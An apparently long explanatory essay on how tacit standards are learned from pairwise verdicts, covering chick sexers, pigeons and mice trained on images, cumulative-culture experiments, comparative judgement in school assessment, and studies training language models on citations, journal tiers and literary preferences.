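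Chick sexers learn mostly from verdicts. A trainee sorts live birds and an expert checks them. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed five professionals who had done the job full time for an average of 24 years. The sexers estimated that they took about 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and between two and six years to reach their best. An experienced sexer handles about a million birds a year, so 2.4 months could mean up to 200,000 birds, although trainees are presumably slower. Sexers also had a financial reason to attend to the feedback. In the 1960s one hatchery paid a cent for each bird sexed correctly and deducted 35 cents for each mistake.

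One of the two psychologists had studied published photographs of the bump on and off for almost twenty years without finding the difference between the sexes. The pair then watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the critical part of each photograph. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the bump was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They wrote an instruction sheet, with sketches, that took about a minute to read. In it they explained how to find the bump and said it would look round in males and pointed or flat in females.

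They tested the sheet on 36 students and faculty members, who sorted 18 photographs twice and never heard whether they were right. Those who read the sheet between the two rounds improved from 60.5% to 84% correct, while those who didn't went from 59% to 54%. The five professionals averaged 72% on the same photographs. After reading the sheet, the novices also tended to make mistakes on the same photographs as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy across photographs rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

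The novices had not become better sexers than the professionals. The photographs came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types, and the professionals had trained only on live chicks, where a sexer can vary the pressure and watch how the bump changes. In one photograph, the camera angle made a female's concave bump look convex, and all five professionals got it wrong. The novices had also not learned to hold a chick or open its vent, which takes considerable dexterity. Biederman and Shiffrar worked out their rule from the same photographs they used in the test, so it might work less well on new ones.

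Even so, the experiment weakens the common argument that because people who learned a skill from years of verdicts often can't say how they do it, nobody could. One minute of reading gave novices much of the visual part of the skill, so much of this knowledge was, in Collins's terms, relational. Some of the professionals could also describe part of what they saw, calling males "round" and females "pointy". But none of them remembered seeing a simple diagram during training, and a trainee who hears only that a bird was male has to work out which part of it mattered.

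The same could be true of preferences that paid judges can't explain. Someone who studied the pairs might be able to state in one sentence what a reward model took thousands of choices to learn.

The sentence would probably not cover every chick. Sexers told Biederman and Shiffrar that they also learned many "types" of chick, and one had heard that there were over a thousand for each sex. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that sexers recognise rare types by matching them to remembered birds, because the simple difference in shape is hard to see in them. They suggest that an album of labelled pictures could help trainees learn these types faster. Verdicts may be most worth collecting for exceptions like these, where each rule would cover only a few cases.

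### Pigeons, mice and bees

A person who hears "wrong" can use language and a general idea of what the teacher wants. Animals that learn from food rewards have neither, so they are a stricter test of what verdicts can convey.

In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer* (2015), Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues trained pigeons to tell malignant from benign breast tissue in microscope images. A pigeon pecked at an image on a touch screen and then at a blue or a yellow button. The correct button brought a food pellet. After a wrong choice, the same image came back until the bird chose correctly. Each pigeon trained on 24 images, with 144 trials a day. Over 15 days, the accuracy of four birds rose from chance (50%) to about 85%.

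The researchers then mixed in 24 new images and fed the birds whichever answer they chose on these, so that they could not learn from the test. On the first day, the pigeons got 85% of the new images right, against 87% of the familiar ones. They had passed the recognise test without words, after 20 days of training and nearly 2,900 trials.

The birds relied partly on colour. Malignant samples tended to be darker, and four other pigeons trained on images with the colour and brightness evened out. They learned those images well but did worse on new ones. When the researchers compressed the image files to about a fifteenth of their size, accuracy fell from 94% to 79%, then recovered to 92% after further training with rewards.

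The method failed on X-ray images of breast lumps, which even radiologists find hard to classify as benign or malignant. After 80 days of training on 20 images, two of the four pigeons had reached about 80% accuracy on those images and the other two about 60%. On new images, the group scored 50% on the first day and 44% over the next four. The verdicts were accurate, since they came from biopsies, but the visible differences were very subtle, and repeating the verdicts on the same 20 images had only helped the birds memorise them. A larger set of images might have worked better.

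Levenson and colleagues also combined the votes of four pigeons on each microscope image. Individual birds reliably distinguished malignant from benign samples, scoring between 0.73 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The combined vote scored 0.99 on images the birds had trained on. Pooling worked so well because all four birds were trying to answer the same question and often made different mistakes. Pooling the judgments of the tea drinkers and soup eaters who compared bowls had no such benefit, because their disagreements came from different purposes, not mistakes.

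Shigeru Watanabe of Keio University in Tokyo has tested whether pigeons can learn human taste in paintings. According to Scientific American's *What Is Beauty?*, he collected paintings from a primary school, and its art teacher and ten other adults sorted them into good and bad. He kept 15 of each on which all eleven agreed. Four pigeons got food for pecking at the good paintings and nothing for pecking at the bad ones. They then sorted new paintings much as the adults had. They could still do this when he changed the size of the pictures or covered part of them, but not when he removed the colour or cut the pictures into squares and shuffled them.

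Watanabe (2011), in *Discrimination of painting style and quality*, found that pigeons used different cues for different tasks. Birds that had learned to tell Japanese paintings from Impressionist ones could still do so when he scrambled the images, so they were using local details. Birds that had learned to tell good children's paintings from bad ones mostly could not, so they seem to have been using the overall composition.

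The pigeons did not belong to the culture whose standard they were learning, and they did not know what paintings are for. Their success fits the prediction that verdicts can convey collective knowledge well enough for the recognise test. But Watanabe had removed every painting the adults disagreed about, leaving only the obvious cases, and connoisseurship consists largely of judging the less obvious ones. The pigeons' failure without colour also suggests that they had learned something narrower than the adults' standard, since an art teacher could probably still recognise many of the good paintings in black and white.

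Most of these animals judged one picture at a time. *Preference for and Discrimination of Paintings by Mice* (Watanabe, 2013) came closer to pairwise feedback. Four mice saw two paintings side by side, one by Kandinsky and one by Mondrian, and received milk for touching the one the experimenter had chosen to reward. They needed an average of 31.5 sessions to learn the first pair. They chose correctly 74% of the time in their first session with a second pair by the same painters, and by the fourth pair they needed only two to four sessions. With a Picasso and a Renoir, they started at 57% correct and took 13.5 sessions to learn the pair.

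The poor start with Picasso and Renoir doesn't count as a failure, because the earlier rewards gave no information about which of the two to prefer. The experiment does show that even an animal with modest eyesight can learn a distinction from choices between pairs and apply it to new pairs. In *Honeybees can discriminate between Monet and Picasso paintings*, bees learned to tell five Monets from five Picassos and showed some ability to sort new ones. But an artist's style is much simpler than quality, because any consistent visual difference between the two sets is enough to get the reward.

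### Learning to make things from results

The animals only had to choose, but people who make things also have to work out how to make good ones. Experiments on these people have given conflicting results.

Caldwell and Millen (2009), in *Social learning mechanisms and cumulative cultural evolution*, had 700 people, in 70 groups of ten, build paper aeroplanes to fly as far as possible. Newcomers gradually replaced each group's earlier members. Some newcomers could watch others fold, some could be taught, and some could only see results. Each kind of help was enough for later planes to fly farther. Caldwell and Millen (2010), in *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory*, describe the results-only condition as learning from finished products. These learners had more than a verdict, since they could see the planes, but nobody showed them how to fold one.

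*Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language* (Morgan, Uomini and colleagues, 2015) reports a different result for stone tools. The researchers asked 184 students to make sharp flakes by striking flint with a hammerstone, as human ancestors did 2.5 million years ago. Each person learned for five minutes, took a test, and then tutored the next person in a chain. A trained experimenter tutored the first person in each chain. The table gives the estimated performance of the first learner in each kind of chain.

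| Help the learner received | Usable flakes made | Chance that a blow produced a usable flake |
|---|---|---|
| Saw only the tutor's finished flakes | 15.8 | 3% |
| Watched the tutor work | 18.3 | 4% |
| Tutor could also slow down, turn for a better view and adjust the learner's grip | 19.6 | 6% |
| Tutor and learner could also gesture | 21.7 | 7% |
| Tutor and learner could also speak | 25.2 | 10% |

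Watching made so little difference that the researchers couldn't be confident it helped. Speech helped most. Tutors who could talk passed on ideas such as the angle of the stone's edge, which a learner is unlikely to notice during a fast blow.

The experiment separates standards from skills unusually well. Before the lesson, everyone spent five minutes cutting leather and wood with flakes of varying quality to find out what makes a good one, so all the learners had at least a rough standard for judging their own flakes as they practised. Learners who saw only finished flakes could give themselves as many verdicts as they liked, but produced a usable flake only about once in 33 blows. They could tell that a flake was poor, but not what they should have done differently with the hammerstone.

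Morgan and colleagues did not include a group that received only a tutor's verdicts. They suggest that simple positive or negative reinforcement works considerably better than observation, but tutors in the gesture condition could also point to where the learner should strike, so the data can't separate the effect of verdicts from the effect of pointing. The samples were also small, and *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* notes that only six to eight learners in each condition had a trained tutor.

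Results may be enough for paper planes because a finished plane shows how it was folded. Anyone can unfold a good one, or follow its creases, and fold another. A flint flake also bears traces of the blow that produced it, but a beginner can't read them. A slightly better fold also usually makes a plane fly slightly farther, so a learner can improve gradually, whereas a slightly better blow at the wrong angle may still produce only fragments. The TEA laser was an extreme case, because a builder who got nine details out of ten right saw the same failure as one who got none right.

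Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, tested whether the result for paper planes would hold on a less familiar task. They asked 190 people to build a basket that could carry as much rice as possible, with five minutes to work and 13 materials such as newspaper, string and drinking straws. Some saw earlier baskets and heard how much rice each had carried. Others watched people build or received spoken advice, and ten people worked alone and made six baskets each. The baskets improved by similar amounts in all four conditions. People who knew how earlier baskets had performed changed more of the materials when the previous basket had carried little.

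People who worked alone improved as much as the rest, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone needed to learn from others. But each person in a chain built only one basket, and the results of earlier baskets helped them about as much as repeated attempts helped the people who worked alone.

Excluding the first basket in each series, 14 of the 50 baskets built by people who saw only results broke during testing, compared with one of the 50 built by people who received advice. Nobody could tell from the weight of rice that a handle was about to tear, but the person who carried the basket had felt it give and could warn the next builder. Pairwise verdicts on the loads would have left out the same information, however many baskets the judges compared, unless the judges had also tested the baskets for strength.

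Learners also need to know how well each product worked. In Wasielewski (2014), *Imitation Is Necessary for Cumulative Cultural Evolution in an Unfamiliar, Opaque Task*, groups built weight-bearing devices from reeds and clay, and seeing finished devices was not enough for them to improve. Zwirner and Thornton point out that these learners, unlike those in the plane and basket experiments, didn't know how much weight earlier devices had held, so they couldn't tell which ones to copy. A ranking of the devices might have supplied much of what they lacked. But the materials were also unfamiliar, and nobody has repeated the experiment with rankings to test which problem mattered more.

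### Prior knowledge and practice time

Zwirner and Thornton note that most people have folded a paper plane before, so participants could use the results of other people's planes to choose among familiar designs and adjust the one they chose. Even the novices who sorted chicks started above chance, because many of them guessed correctly that a prominent bump meant a male. These successes fit the idea that learners can use a few verdicts to select among distinctions they already have. They are weaker evidence that learners can build a skill from nothing using verdicts, which is closer to what the flint learners had to do.

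The pigeons lacked people's concepts but had a visual system that works much like a human one. They also had a lot of practice at each thing they learned, while people in the experiments on making things had five minutes to learn or build. Morgan and colleagues expect the differences between their groups to grow at first with more training, but accept that they might disappear with much longer training, since precise control over how stone fractures can take decades to acquire.

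Chick sexers had years of verdicts, and eventually made fewer than one mistake in a hundred. When two sexers disagreed about a bird, they could also cut it open to check its sex, a kind of test that judges of prose or paintings don't have.

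## Examiners' unwritten standards in comparative judgement

Examiners who disagree about an essay have no such test, and can only ask other examiners. Since the 1990s, some exam researchers have developed comparative judgement, a method of assessment that replaces the mark scheme with examiners' pairwise choices. It shows how far experts agree when nobody tells them what to look for, and how hard it is to find out what they are agreeing about.

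### Judging without a mark scheme

In comparative judgement, an examiner reads two students' answers, called scripts, and chooses the better one. Several examiners judge many different pairs, and a statistical model, usually the Bradley–Terry model, converts their choices into a score for each script.

The theory comes from "A Law of Comparative Judgment" (1927), by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Thurstone assumed that an object makes a slightly different impression each time a person considers it, and that these impressions form a bell curve around an average. When two objects' curves overlap, the person sometimes ranks them differently from one comparison to the next, and as in the Bradley–Terry model, how often the ranking switches measures the distance between the objects. Psychologists had studied judgements of weight and loudness, but Thurstone pointed out that the law could also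 apply to qualities with no physical measure, including the excellence of schoolwork.

Alastair Pollitt of the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment brought the method to examinations. He argued that a strict examiner and a lenient one would give two scripts different marks but still prefer the same script, so their severity cancels out. (For the same reason, the choices contain no pass mark.)

*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) links comparative judgement to Polanyi's connoisseurship and describes an early trial at Goldsmiths, University of London. Students at 17 schools each spent seven hours on a design task and recorded their work in drawings, photographs, sound and text. The 28 judges, mostly their teachers, made 3,416 choices among 357 of these portfolios. These choices covered less than 6% of the possible pairs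 but produced a very consistent ranking. One teacher had found it frustrating to mark excellent work that didn't meet the exam board's criteria, and found comparing portfolios much simpler.

### Sadler's guild knowledge

Sadler (1989), in *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems*, asks why students often fail to improve even when teachers regularly give them accurate judgements of their work. He answers that teachers recognise good work easily but hold their standards "largely in unarticulated form". Teachers who exchange students' work and assess it together come to share these standards, which he calls guild knowledge.

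A longer mark scheme would not solve the problem. Sadler lists more than 50 published criteria for judging writing, from spelling to flair. Many overlap, and a competent judge knows which ones matter for a particular piece and when a writer was right to break a rule. Teachers' explanations vary more than their verdicts. A teacher who assesses the same piece twice may reach the same overall judgement but write different comments, and several assessors may agree on a grade for different reasons. This is a good reason to collect choices rather than explanations if the aim is to record the standard.

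Sadler says that to improve, students need to know what good work is, compare their own work with that standard as they produce it, and have some ways of closing the gap. A grade alone provides none of these. He recommends that students practise judging work, helped by written descriptions and several examples at each level of quality. The more criteria a standard involves, the more examples they need, because there are more ways for a piece to be good.

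Sadler's students would therefore acquire a tacit standard by making judgements, but with much more help than pairwise choices provide. He also considers rankings irrelevant to learning, since the best student in a class may still be doing poor work.

### How many comparisons a ranking needs

Researchers usually check a ranking with a statistic called scale separation reliability:

reliability = 1 − (error / spread)²

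The spread is the standard deviation of the scripts' scores, and the error is the typical uncertainty in one score. In the Goldsmiths trial the spread was almost 3 and the error about 0.67, which gives a reliability of 0.95. A reliability of 1 would mean the scores had no random error.

Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons, mostly from education. They also summarise an earlier meta-analysis of 49 assessments, in which San Verhavert and colleagues found that each script has to appear in 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and in 26 to 37 for 0.90. Each comparison involves two scripts, so 100 scripts need 500 to 700 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 for 0.90. Kinnear and colleagues recommend about 1,000, which usually gives a reliability of at least 0.8.

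A more direct check is to split the judges into two groups at random, score the scripts separately from each group's choices, and correlate the results. Across the 101 sets, the median correlation was 0.79, while the median reliability from the formula was 0.91. The gap is partly because each group has only half the data.

More comparisons don't always produce agreement. In three sessions, members of the public compared samples of cold-brew coffee, ice cream or pizza, and reliability stayed below 0.8 even though each sample appeared in more than 100 comparisons. The researchers noted that people often like different foods. Each taster made only three to five comparisons, which may also have mattered, but the contrast with teachers suggests that high reliability reflects a standard the judges share.

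### Adaptive pairing

The Goldsmiths software saved time by choosing pairs adaptively. After the first few rounds, it mostly paired scripts with similar scores, because comparing an excellent script with a very poor one adds little information. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported a reliability of 0.97 with this approach, for 564 geography essays and 23 judges.

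*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce reliabilities above 0.8 even when judges choose at random. Suppose 96 scripts are equally good and the judges choose between them at random. In the first four rounds, the software pairs scripts that have won equally often, and about six scripts will win all four comparisons by luck. If these scripts were then paired at random, they would win only half the time and their scores would fall back towards the average. But the software keeps pairing them with other high scorers, and winning half of those comparisons is consistent with a high score. Their scores therefore stay high, the scores of unlucky scripts stay low, and the reliability formula counts the spread between them as a real difference in quality.

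Real sessions show signs of the same problem. In sessions with fewer than 52 comparisons per script, Kinnear and colleagues found an average reliability of 0.92 with adaptive pairing and 0.85 without it. Kimbell describes a trial in which two sets of judges ranked the same International Baccalaureate essays. The reliability was 0.95, but the two rankings correlated at only 0.64.

The company that ran the software investigated and accepted the criticism. In its own simulations, the statistic was inflated in the early rounds and when judges were inconsistent. It proposed pairing scripts that were further apart in quality, so that the odds on the better one would be about 4.5 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, and waiting at least 15 rounds before trusting the statistic. According to Kimbell, Tom Bramley agreed that this would remove the bias but asked whether adaptive pairing was worth the trouble, since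 random pairing gives a secure result with somewhat more judging. Kimbell thinks adaptive pairing is worth it if developers limit how closely the software matches the scripts.

A ranking can still have value when its statistic is inflated. In two mathematics studies that used the original software, rankings from independent panels correlated at 0.86 and 0.87. Luck cannot explain this agreement, because two separate panels would not favour the same scripts by chance.

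### What mathematicians and novices agreed on

One of these studies also shows that agreement among judges can reveal little about the standard they apply. In *Peer assessment without assessment criteria* (Jones and Alcock, 2014), first-year mathematics students had 15 minutes to explain the properties of an unusual function on one side of paper. Experts (mathematics lecturers and postgraduates), peers (the students themselves) and novices (nine social science postgraduates who had never studied calculus) then compared 168 of the scripts in pairs, choosing the script in each pair that showed better conceptual understanding.

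| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two panels of experts | 0.86 |
| Two groups of peers | 0.72 |
| Peers and experts | 0.77 |
| Novices and experts | 0.64 |

The novices had the highest reliability of any group, 0.97, against 0.93 and 0.89 for the two expert panels. Adaptive pairing may have inflated all these figures, but the novices were clearly applying some consistent standard, and that standard can't have been mathematical understanding. One of them preferred a script for its diagrams and order and said, "I don't really understand the maths of it".

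Jones and Alcock suspected that the novices had relied on length, neatness and layout. The size of each scanned file, their rough measure of length, correlated at 0.45 with both the experts' scores and the novices'. Length alone does not fully explain the agreement, because if it were the only link between the two groups, their scores would correlate at roughly 0.45 × 0.45, or 0.20. The novices must have noticed other features that tend to accompany good mathematics, perhaps including clear diagrams. A machine trained on the experts' choices could do the same, and rank ordinary scripts moderately well without knowing any calculus.

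The experts knew calculus, and in interviews they mentioned mathematical errors as well as presentation. But interviews are weak evidence about tacit standards, because judges can report only the reasons they are aware of. Sadler's teachers also gave different reasons for the same verdict. In "When Teachers Compare Argumentative Texts" (2018), Marije Lesterhuis and colleagues found that teachers explained their choices by several complex aspects of the writing, such as its argument and organisation. This makes it less likely that the teachers looked only at surface features, but length or handwriting could still have influenced them without their noticing.

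The experts' scores can also be checked against the same students' results on five other assessments from the course. The average correlation was 0.31, close to the 0.35 correlation among the five assessments themselves. A Loughborough University blog post describes an earlier study in which students' overall mathematics achievement predicted their comparative judgement scores but their knowledge of procedures did not, as one would expect if the judges were responding to understanding rather than skill at calculation.

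Such checks cannot separate examiners' tacit knowledge from their bias, because either could make comparative judgement scores differ from the marks given using a mark scheme. If the scores matched those marks exactly, the examiners' choices would contain nothing that the mark scheme had missed. Sadler writes that for judgements like these, "the final court of appeal is to another qualitative judgment".

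### Why pooling doesn't remove a shared bias

Combining many people's choices removes errors that differ from person to person. The software in Jones and Alcock's study sometimes showed students their own script by accident, and in all 29 cases they chose it. The researchers deleted these choices, but keeping them would have had little effect on the ranking because each student favoured a different script. A preference for neat handwriting is more harmful because every judge who has it favours the same scripts.

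Suppose that quality and neatness are unrelated, and that two panels' scores each combine quality, a liking for neatness that both panels share, and random error. Let the variance, which measures how much each component differs between scripts, be 1 for quality, 0.5 for neatness and 0.2 for error. The two panels' scores would correlate at 1.5/1.7, or 0.88, about as well as those of Jones and Alcock's experts. But each panel's scores would correlate with quality at only 1/√1.7, or 0.77. Unlimited comparisons would remove the random error and make the panels agree perfectly, but would raise the correlation with quality only to 1/√1.5, or 0.82.

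Researchers call this kind of agreement reliability, and they call a measure valid if it measures what it is supposed to. High reliability shows that judges share a standard, but not that the standard is the intended one. This matters more as the stakes rise. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) warn in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* that the method is gaining popularity, including in high-stakes testing, despite relatively little research.

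Researchers could test for a suspected bias by changing one feature of a script and leaving the rest alone. For example, they could have someone copy out a script in better handwriting and see whether judges chose it more often. But they would first have to suspect that handwriting mattered, and a bias that judges hold tacitly may not occur to anyone.

### Language models as judges

Chris Wheadon's company, No More Marking, runs comparative judgement for schools and now uses language models as judges. Schools Week reported on a trial that used writing by 5,251 pupils aged 11 and 12. The AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions, while human judges had agreed with each other 87% of the time in the company's previous assessment of that age group.

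No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* describes a later assessment of about 70,000 pieces from 177 secondary schools. The AI agreed with 83% of the teachers' 133,983 decisions, which the company says is similar to typical agreement between people. In 90% of the disagreements, the two pieces scored within 45 points of each other on a scale running from about 300 to 700.

The largest disagreement involved a piece in hard-to-read handwriting. The AI transcribed it accurately, and the company concluded that the piece was good and the human judge had made a mistake. If so, a model can avoid a bias that affects people. But the company that decided who was right also sells the service. The agreement rate of 83% is hard to interpret without knowing how often a simple rule, such as choosing the longer piece, would have matched the teachers.

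The company recommends that AI make 90% of the judgements. If one model makes most of the choices, any bias it has will affect the whole ranking, and the reliability statistic will still look excellent. The 10% of judgements made by teachers can expose only the biases that the teachers don't share with the model.

Weaker models have done much worse. *LCES* (2025) compared several models' choices with human judgements of essays from two collections. Excluding ties, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, agreed with people on 75% of pairs in one collection and 87% in the other. The much weaker Mistral-7B agreed on 58% and 41%, the second of which is below chance. Both models could see the same essays, so the difference must come mostly from the knowledge and abilities they already had. No More Marking gives its AI judges written instructions, so their agreement with teachers isn't evidence that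 they learned the standard from teachers' choices. They probably acquired much of it in pretraining.

No More Marking first asked models to mark each piece separately. Its *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* reports that the models made large, inexplicable errors even when the overall figures looked good. Newer models have done better at marking some school exams. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (2026) compares marks rather than pairwise choices, using answers from exams that English pupils take at about 16. The best model in each subject agreed with examiners more closely than two examiners agreed with each other. In mathematics, agreement between examiners was already about 0.84, and the best model's agreement with examiners was 0.02 higher.

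University work has proved harder. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments is specific to model*, found that every model they tested marked the weakest assignments too high and the strongest too low. *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* reports the same pattern. Comparisons could avoid this fault, because a judge whose marks are too close to the middle may still rank the scripts correctly.

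They would not necessarily solve the other problem Corsi and colleagues found, which is that no model or prompt worked best at every institution. A model that agrees with the markers at one university may agree much less with those at another, as we would expect if part of the standard is specific to the local teachers. Human judges have a similar limitation. Whitehouse and Pollitt found that people comparing geography essays needed to be teaching at the level they were judging.

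## Experiments in training AI on taste and quality

The AI judges that agree with teachers about school writing probably learned much of their standard in pretraining, so their success doesn't show what a model can learn from human choices. A better test is to train a model on judgments and compare it with the same model before that training. Researchers ran several such tests in 2025 and 2026, mostly on scientific papers and literary prose.

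### Predicting which papers get cited

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact, and measures impact by citations. Its dataset contains 720,341 pairs of papers, 83% of them in physics, drawn from 2.1 million papers on the preprint server arXiv. Both papers in a pair come from the same subfield and period. The one with more citations is labeled as preferred, and it must lead by at least eight citations and by at least 30%.

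In training, a model read the titles and abstracts of two papers, wrote out its reasoning and chose one. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct choices. On 1,000 pairs of new papers, the accuracy of a model with 30 billion parameters rose from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model without this training, scored 81.6%.

The models saw every test pair in both orders and got credit only if they chose correctly both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score zero. The smallest model in the study went from 5.3% to 61.9%, but much of that gain probably came from learning to choose the same paper in both orders. The 30-billion-parameter model started far above 25%, so a larger share of its gain likely came from judging the papers better.

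| Test of the 30-billion-parameter model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations of papers from 2025, after the training period | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations of biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Citations in physics, after training on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |
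| Citations in mathematics, after training on computer science only | 79.9% | 83.3% |

The model did well on papers from the following year, but a year is a short time for a scientific community's standards to change. Its gains were smaller in fields it had not trained on. Training on every field raised the physics score by 16.8 points, while training on computer science alone raised it by 6.5. Part of that difference may be due to the amount of training data, since computer science supplied only about a tenth of the pairs.

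### Taste or popularity

The model was prompted to pick the paper with more citations, and its reasoning reads like a forecast. In one published example, it chose a paper on an optimisation method over one on synthetic data, reasoning that optimisation methods stay useful for longer in a field where ways of making data change quickly. An experienced researcher might reason the same way without necessarily thinking the optimisation paper was better.

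Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations build up over years and depend partly on journal prestige and the authors' networks. Tong and colleagues controlled for some of this. Their model never saw authors' names, and it still improved on pairs linked to the same computer scientist and on pairs with closely matched topics, so it had learned more than which authors or broad topics are famous.

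The other measures are harder to interpret. The model got better at predicting review scores, which reviewers usually give before a paper has collected many citations, so it may have learned something related to quality. But that test compared papers from the top and bottom tenths of the scores, which are easy to tell apart. The model also got better at predicting online attention, which is closer to popularity. It seems to have learned which work researchers take up, whether their reasons are good or bad.

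Citations also differ from pairwise feedback in that nobody had compared the two papers in a pair. Researchers cited the papers because they were using them in their own work, and the preference was a by-product of thousands of such decisions. If this is collective tacit knowledge, the model learned it from records of a community's practice, without a judge.

### Proposing research ideas

Tong and colleagues also tried the harder task of producing good ideas. To train a second model, they gave it the title and abstract of a recent paper and had it write several follow-up ideas. A trained judge with 4 billion parameters compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. After training on 4,000 papers, the second model wrote ideas for 200 new papers. Three language models voted on whether these ideas were better than the ones it wrote before training,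 and the new ideas won 81.5% of the time.

Most of this improvement did not depend on the citation data. When the researchers repeated the training with a judge that had not been trained on the citation pairs, the new ideas won 73.0% of the time. Training the judge on them therefore added 8.5 points, or 12.5 points for papers published after the training period. In both cases, the second model was trained to write ideas that a language model would choose, and language models then evaluated the results.

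No researcher judged these ideas or carried one out, so the experiment does not show that the model can produce ideas an expert would accept. "The Ideation–Execution Gap" (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) gives a reason for caution. In that study, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out ideas written by either people or a language model. Reviewers' scores fell much further after execution for the language model's ideas than for the human ideas.

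### Journal decisions and the missing pass mark

Gong and colleagues used journals' decisions instead of citations to train models. They reduced each paper to a short pitch of its research question and theory, without methods, results or names, and the models were trained to predict which of four journal tiers had published it. They did this in eight social sciences, with about 2,100 to 5,600 training examples in each.

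Untrained models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Scores for the best trained model in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, 48 journal editors and editorial board members also placed the pitches. Individually they got 36.2% right, and their majority vote got 41.6%, compared with 59.2% for the best model.

The test was unfair to the editors because the correct answer was where each paper had appeared, and journals had accepted the papers after seeing methods and results that the editors could not see. A model could also succeed by learning which subjects and phrases are typical of certain journals. Gong and colleagues argue that untrained models would have done better if such cues were enough, but an untrained model has not been shown which cues go with which tier. When the researchers shortened the pitches further, a small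 model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, which suggests that it had relied heavily on wording. A larger model's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%.

In a pairwise test from the same study, GPT-4.1 picked the pitch from the higher-tier journal in 76.0% of pairs before training and 84.3% after training on the tier labels. It could already order many of the pitches correctly, so the labels seem mainly to have taught it where one tier ends and the next begins. Similarly, the editors hardly agreed on exact tiers but agreed moderately on which pitches were better.

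Pairwise choices would have left out those boundaries, as they leave out the baker's tolerance. The boundaries also moved over time. A model trained on decisions from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on papers from after June 2025, while one trained on recent decisions scored 58.3%. The model trained on older decisions predicted the top tier about 50% too often, probably because competition for places in the best journals had increased.

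### One scientist's taste

A community's average can hide large differences between its members. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to teach an AI system the individual tastes of seven researchers in quantum algorithms. Each researcher made 25 pairwise choices between research proposals, 15 to train the system and 10 to test it.

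Fifteen choices contain at most 15 bits, so the system needed a lot of built-in structure. A language model first rated every proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria, including novelty, depth and parsimony. The system predicted a preference from a weighted sum of the differences between the two proposals' ratings, plus rules for particular cases. It started with weights for a general scientific taste and adjusted them to fit each researcher.

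The finished system scored 0.693 on a scale where 1 means predicting every choice correctly in both orders, with confident choices counting for more. A language model given the 15 choices directly scored 0.479. But the general taste, before any personal adjustment, scored 0.680, so personal feedback added 0.013, equivalent to about one of the 70 test choices.

The preferences used to train the general taste came from a panel of language models, not from scientists, and the panel had access to evidence that appeared after the proposals. When Fan and colleagues started from Tong and colleagues' citation judge instead, the final score was lower, at 0.644.

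The researchers' choices showed some evidence of individual taste. Two of them made opposite choices on the same pairs, and the system predicted more of these conflicting choices when it could learn special rules as well as new weights. In a separate trial, 20 researchers were more likely to open, refine or adopt proposals from the system's rankings than from a plain language model's. The system won 68% of the direct comparisons that had a winner. The small amount of feedback seems to be as much of a problem as its form.

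### Reward models and literary prose

Reward models can look better at judging prose than they are, because the worse answer in a test pair often has an error or is a different length. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a test designed to remove these clues. It has 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, all grammatical, free of factual errors and similar in length within each pair. Trained annotators rated one text in each pair as more creative, stylish or moving.

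Four ordinary reward models, which return a single score, averaged 52.7%, where guessing would score 50%. Reward models of this kind can reach 95% on a standard test of safety, accuracy and following instructions. The average is only approximate, because the English results for two quite different models are identical in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying mistake. One of the four models was designed for mathematics. The experiment shows that the comparisons used to train these models conveyed little literary taste, but it doesn't show that comparisons between stories would fail to convey it.

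*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) came closer to testing that. It used 1,282 paragraphs that a language model had written and professional writers had edited, with about eight edits in each, and treated each edited paragraph as preferable to its original. These pairs are unusually informative because the two versions differ only where an expert saw a problem.

The researchers trained reward models on 1,000 of these pairs and on quality scores for the paragraphs. Their best model chose correctly in 74.3% of comparisons, averaged over five collections of writing, while a leading general reward model managed 60.5%. The average hides large differences:

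| Collection | Trained on expert edits | General reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Human against AI text | 99.8% | 90.3% |
| Longer stories by people and AI | 80.6% | 68.1% |
| AI drafts and expert edits | 72.6% | 54.2% |
| Two human writers | 67.3% | 34.0% |
| Votes by the general public on AI answers | 51.0% | 55.8% |

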